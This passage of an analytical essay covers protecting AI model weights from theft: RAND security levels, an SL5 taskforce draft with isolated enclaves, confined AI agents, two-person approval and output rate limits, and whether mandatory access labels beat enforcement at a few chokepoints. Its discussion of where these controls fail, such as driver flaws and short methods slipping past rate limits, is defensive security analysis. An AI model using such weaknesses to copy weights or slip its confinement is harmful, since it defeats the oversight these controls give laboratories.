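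| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised physical access, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartments |

The SL3 interfaces address the laboratory's main problem by letting a researcher query the model or start an approved training job without giving her the weights file. RAND thinks this is practical because most uses of the weights do not require unrestricted read access.

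The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on output, because these would have to be strict to slow a theft much. To make the theft of one terabyte take a year, a laboratory would have to limit output to about 32 kilobytes per second, or 16 two-kilobyte answers per second. That is very little for a company whose agents work all day, though the limit could be higher for a larger model. A thief would also have to use the whole allowance for a year, which other users would notice.

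The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues develops the fifth level. It comes from a task force founded in 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers and decision-makers from AI companies among the participants. The draft puts the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may program interactively. AI agents run their experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

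This arrangement is more like separate networks and a guard than like Multics. The draft's four access control items cover approval by two people, the flow of incoming data, human review, and the detection of malicious content, and none requires labels. The draft is adapted from a government catalog but omits that catalog's control for mandatory access control. However, the draft is only a partial list, and its authors plan to base the full version on rules for classified systems, so the full version could still require labels.

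Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's framework to training methods and other technical knowledge. They make compartmentalization the central principle and call for formal data classification from the third of their five levels. This comes closest to military labels, but an operating system does not necessarily enforce a document's classification. In a separate table of controls, RAND calls for encrypting the weights and basing access on roles and privileges, again without labels.

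Laboratories describe similar measures. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, including two-person authorization for access to the weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth. OpenAI said in June 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to its storage for sensitive research weights, and that its research network allowed outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. None of these measures requires labels on every process and file. The SL5 draft lists security officers from both companies in its acknowledgments, though this does not imply endorsement.

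### Labels at a few points or across the cluster

The best argument for labels everywhere is that nobody can predict where a copy will be made. A hostile library in any of hundreds of tools could write the weights to a shared folder, and an employee or agent could do the same by accident. RAND warns that one badly protected copy can undo all the security around the others. Labels would follow the data through the cluster and block such copies even if nobody noticed them. At the Air Force Data Services Center, labels mainly prevented mistakes by people the site already trusted.

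The laboratory would be labeling software that changes constantly. vLLM alone had about 7,500 code changes in a year, or roughly 20 a day. Ordinary programs would fail as they did on earlier labeled systems, and staff would ask for exemptions. Every answer from the inference server would need a downgrade. A flaw in the GPU driver could still defeat the labels.

The alternative is to enforce mandatory rules at three points and give everything inside the enclave a single label. Type enforcement on the storage servers could let only a few signed programs open the weights. A gateway at the exit could pass only fixed kinds of output, with a separate device to limit the rate. The system could also divide root's powers among administrators and require two people for any change to the other controls. These are small, stable jobs, like those of the guards still in service.

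This approach assumes that an attacker may take over any GPU server, so it depends heavily on the controls at the exit. A rate limit on outgoing data works for weights because they are large, but it does little for a training method that fits on one page. Ordinary labels on documents and code repositories would be more useful for protecting such a method, although they cannot stop an employee from remembering it.

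For protecting weights, the three points are a better investment than labels. A rate limit in separate hardware keeps working when the driver fails, but labels inside the GPU server do not. A laboratory could still add type rules to the servers as a cheap second layer, as Android does on phones. The rules could catch accidental copies, but the laboratory would not rely on them to stop a skilled attacker.
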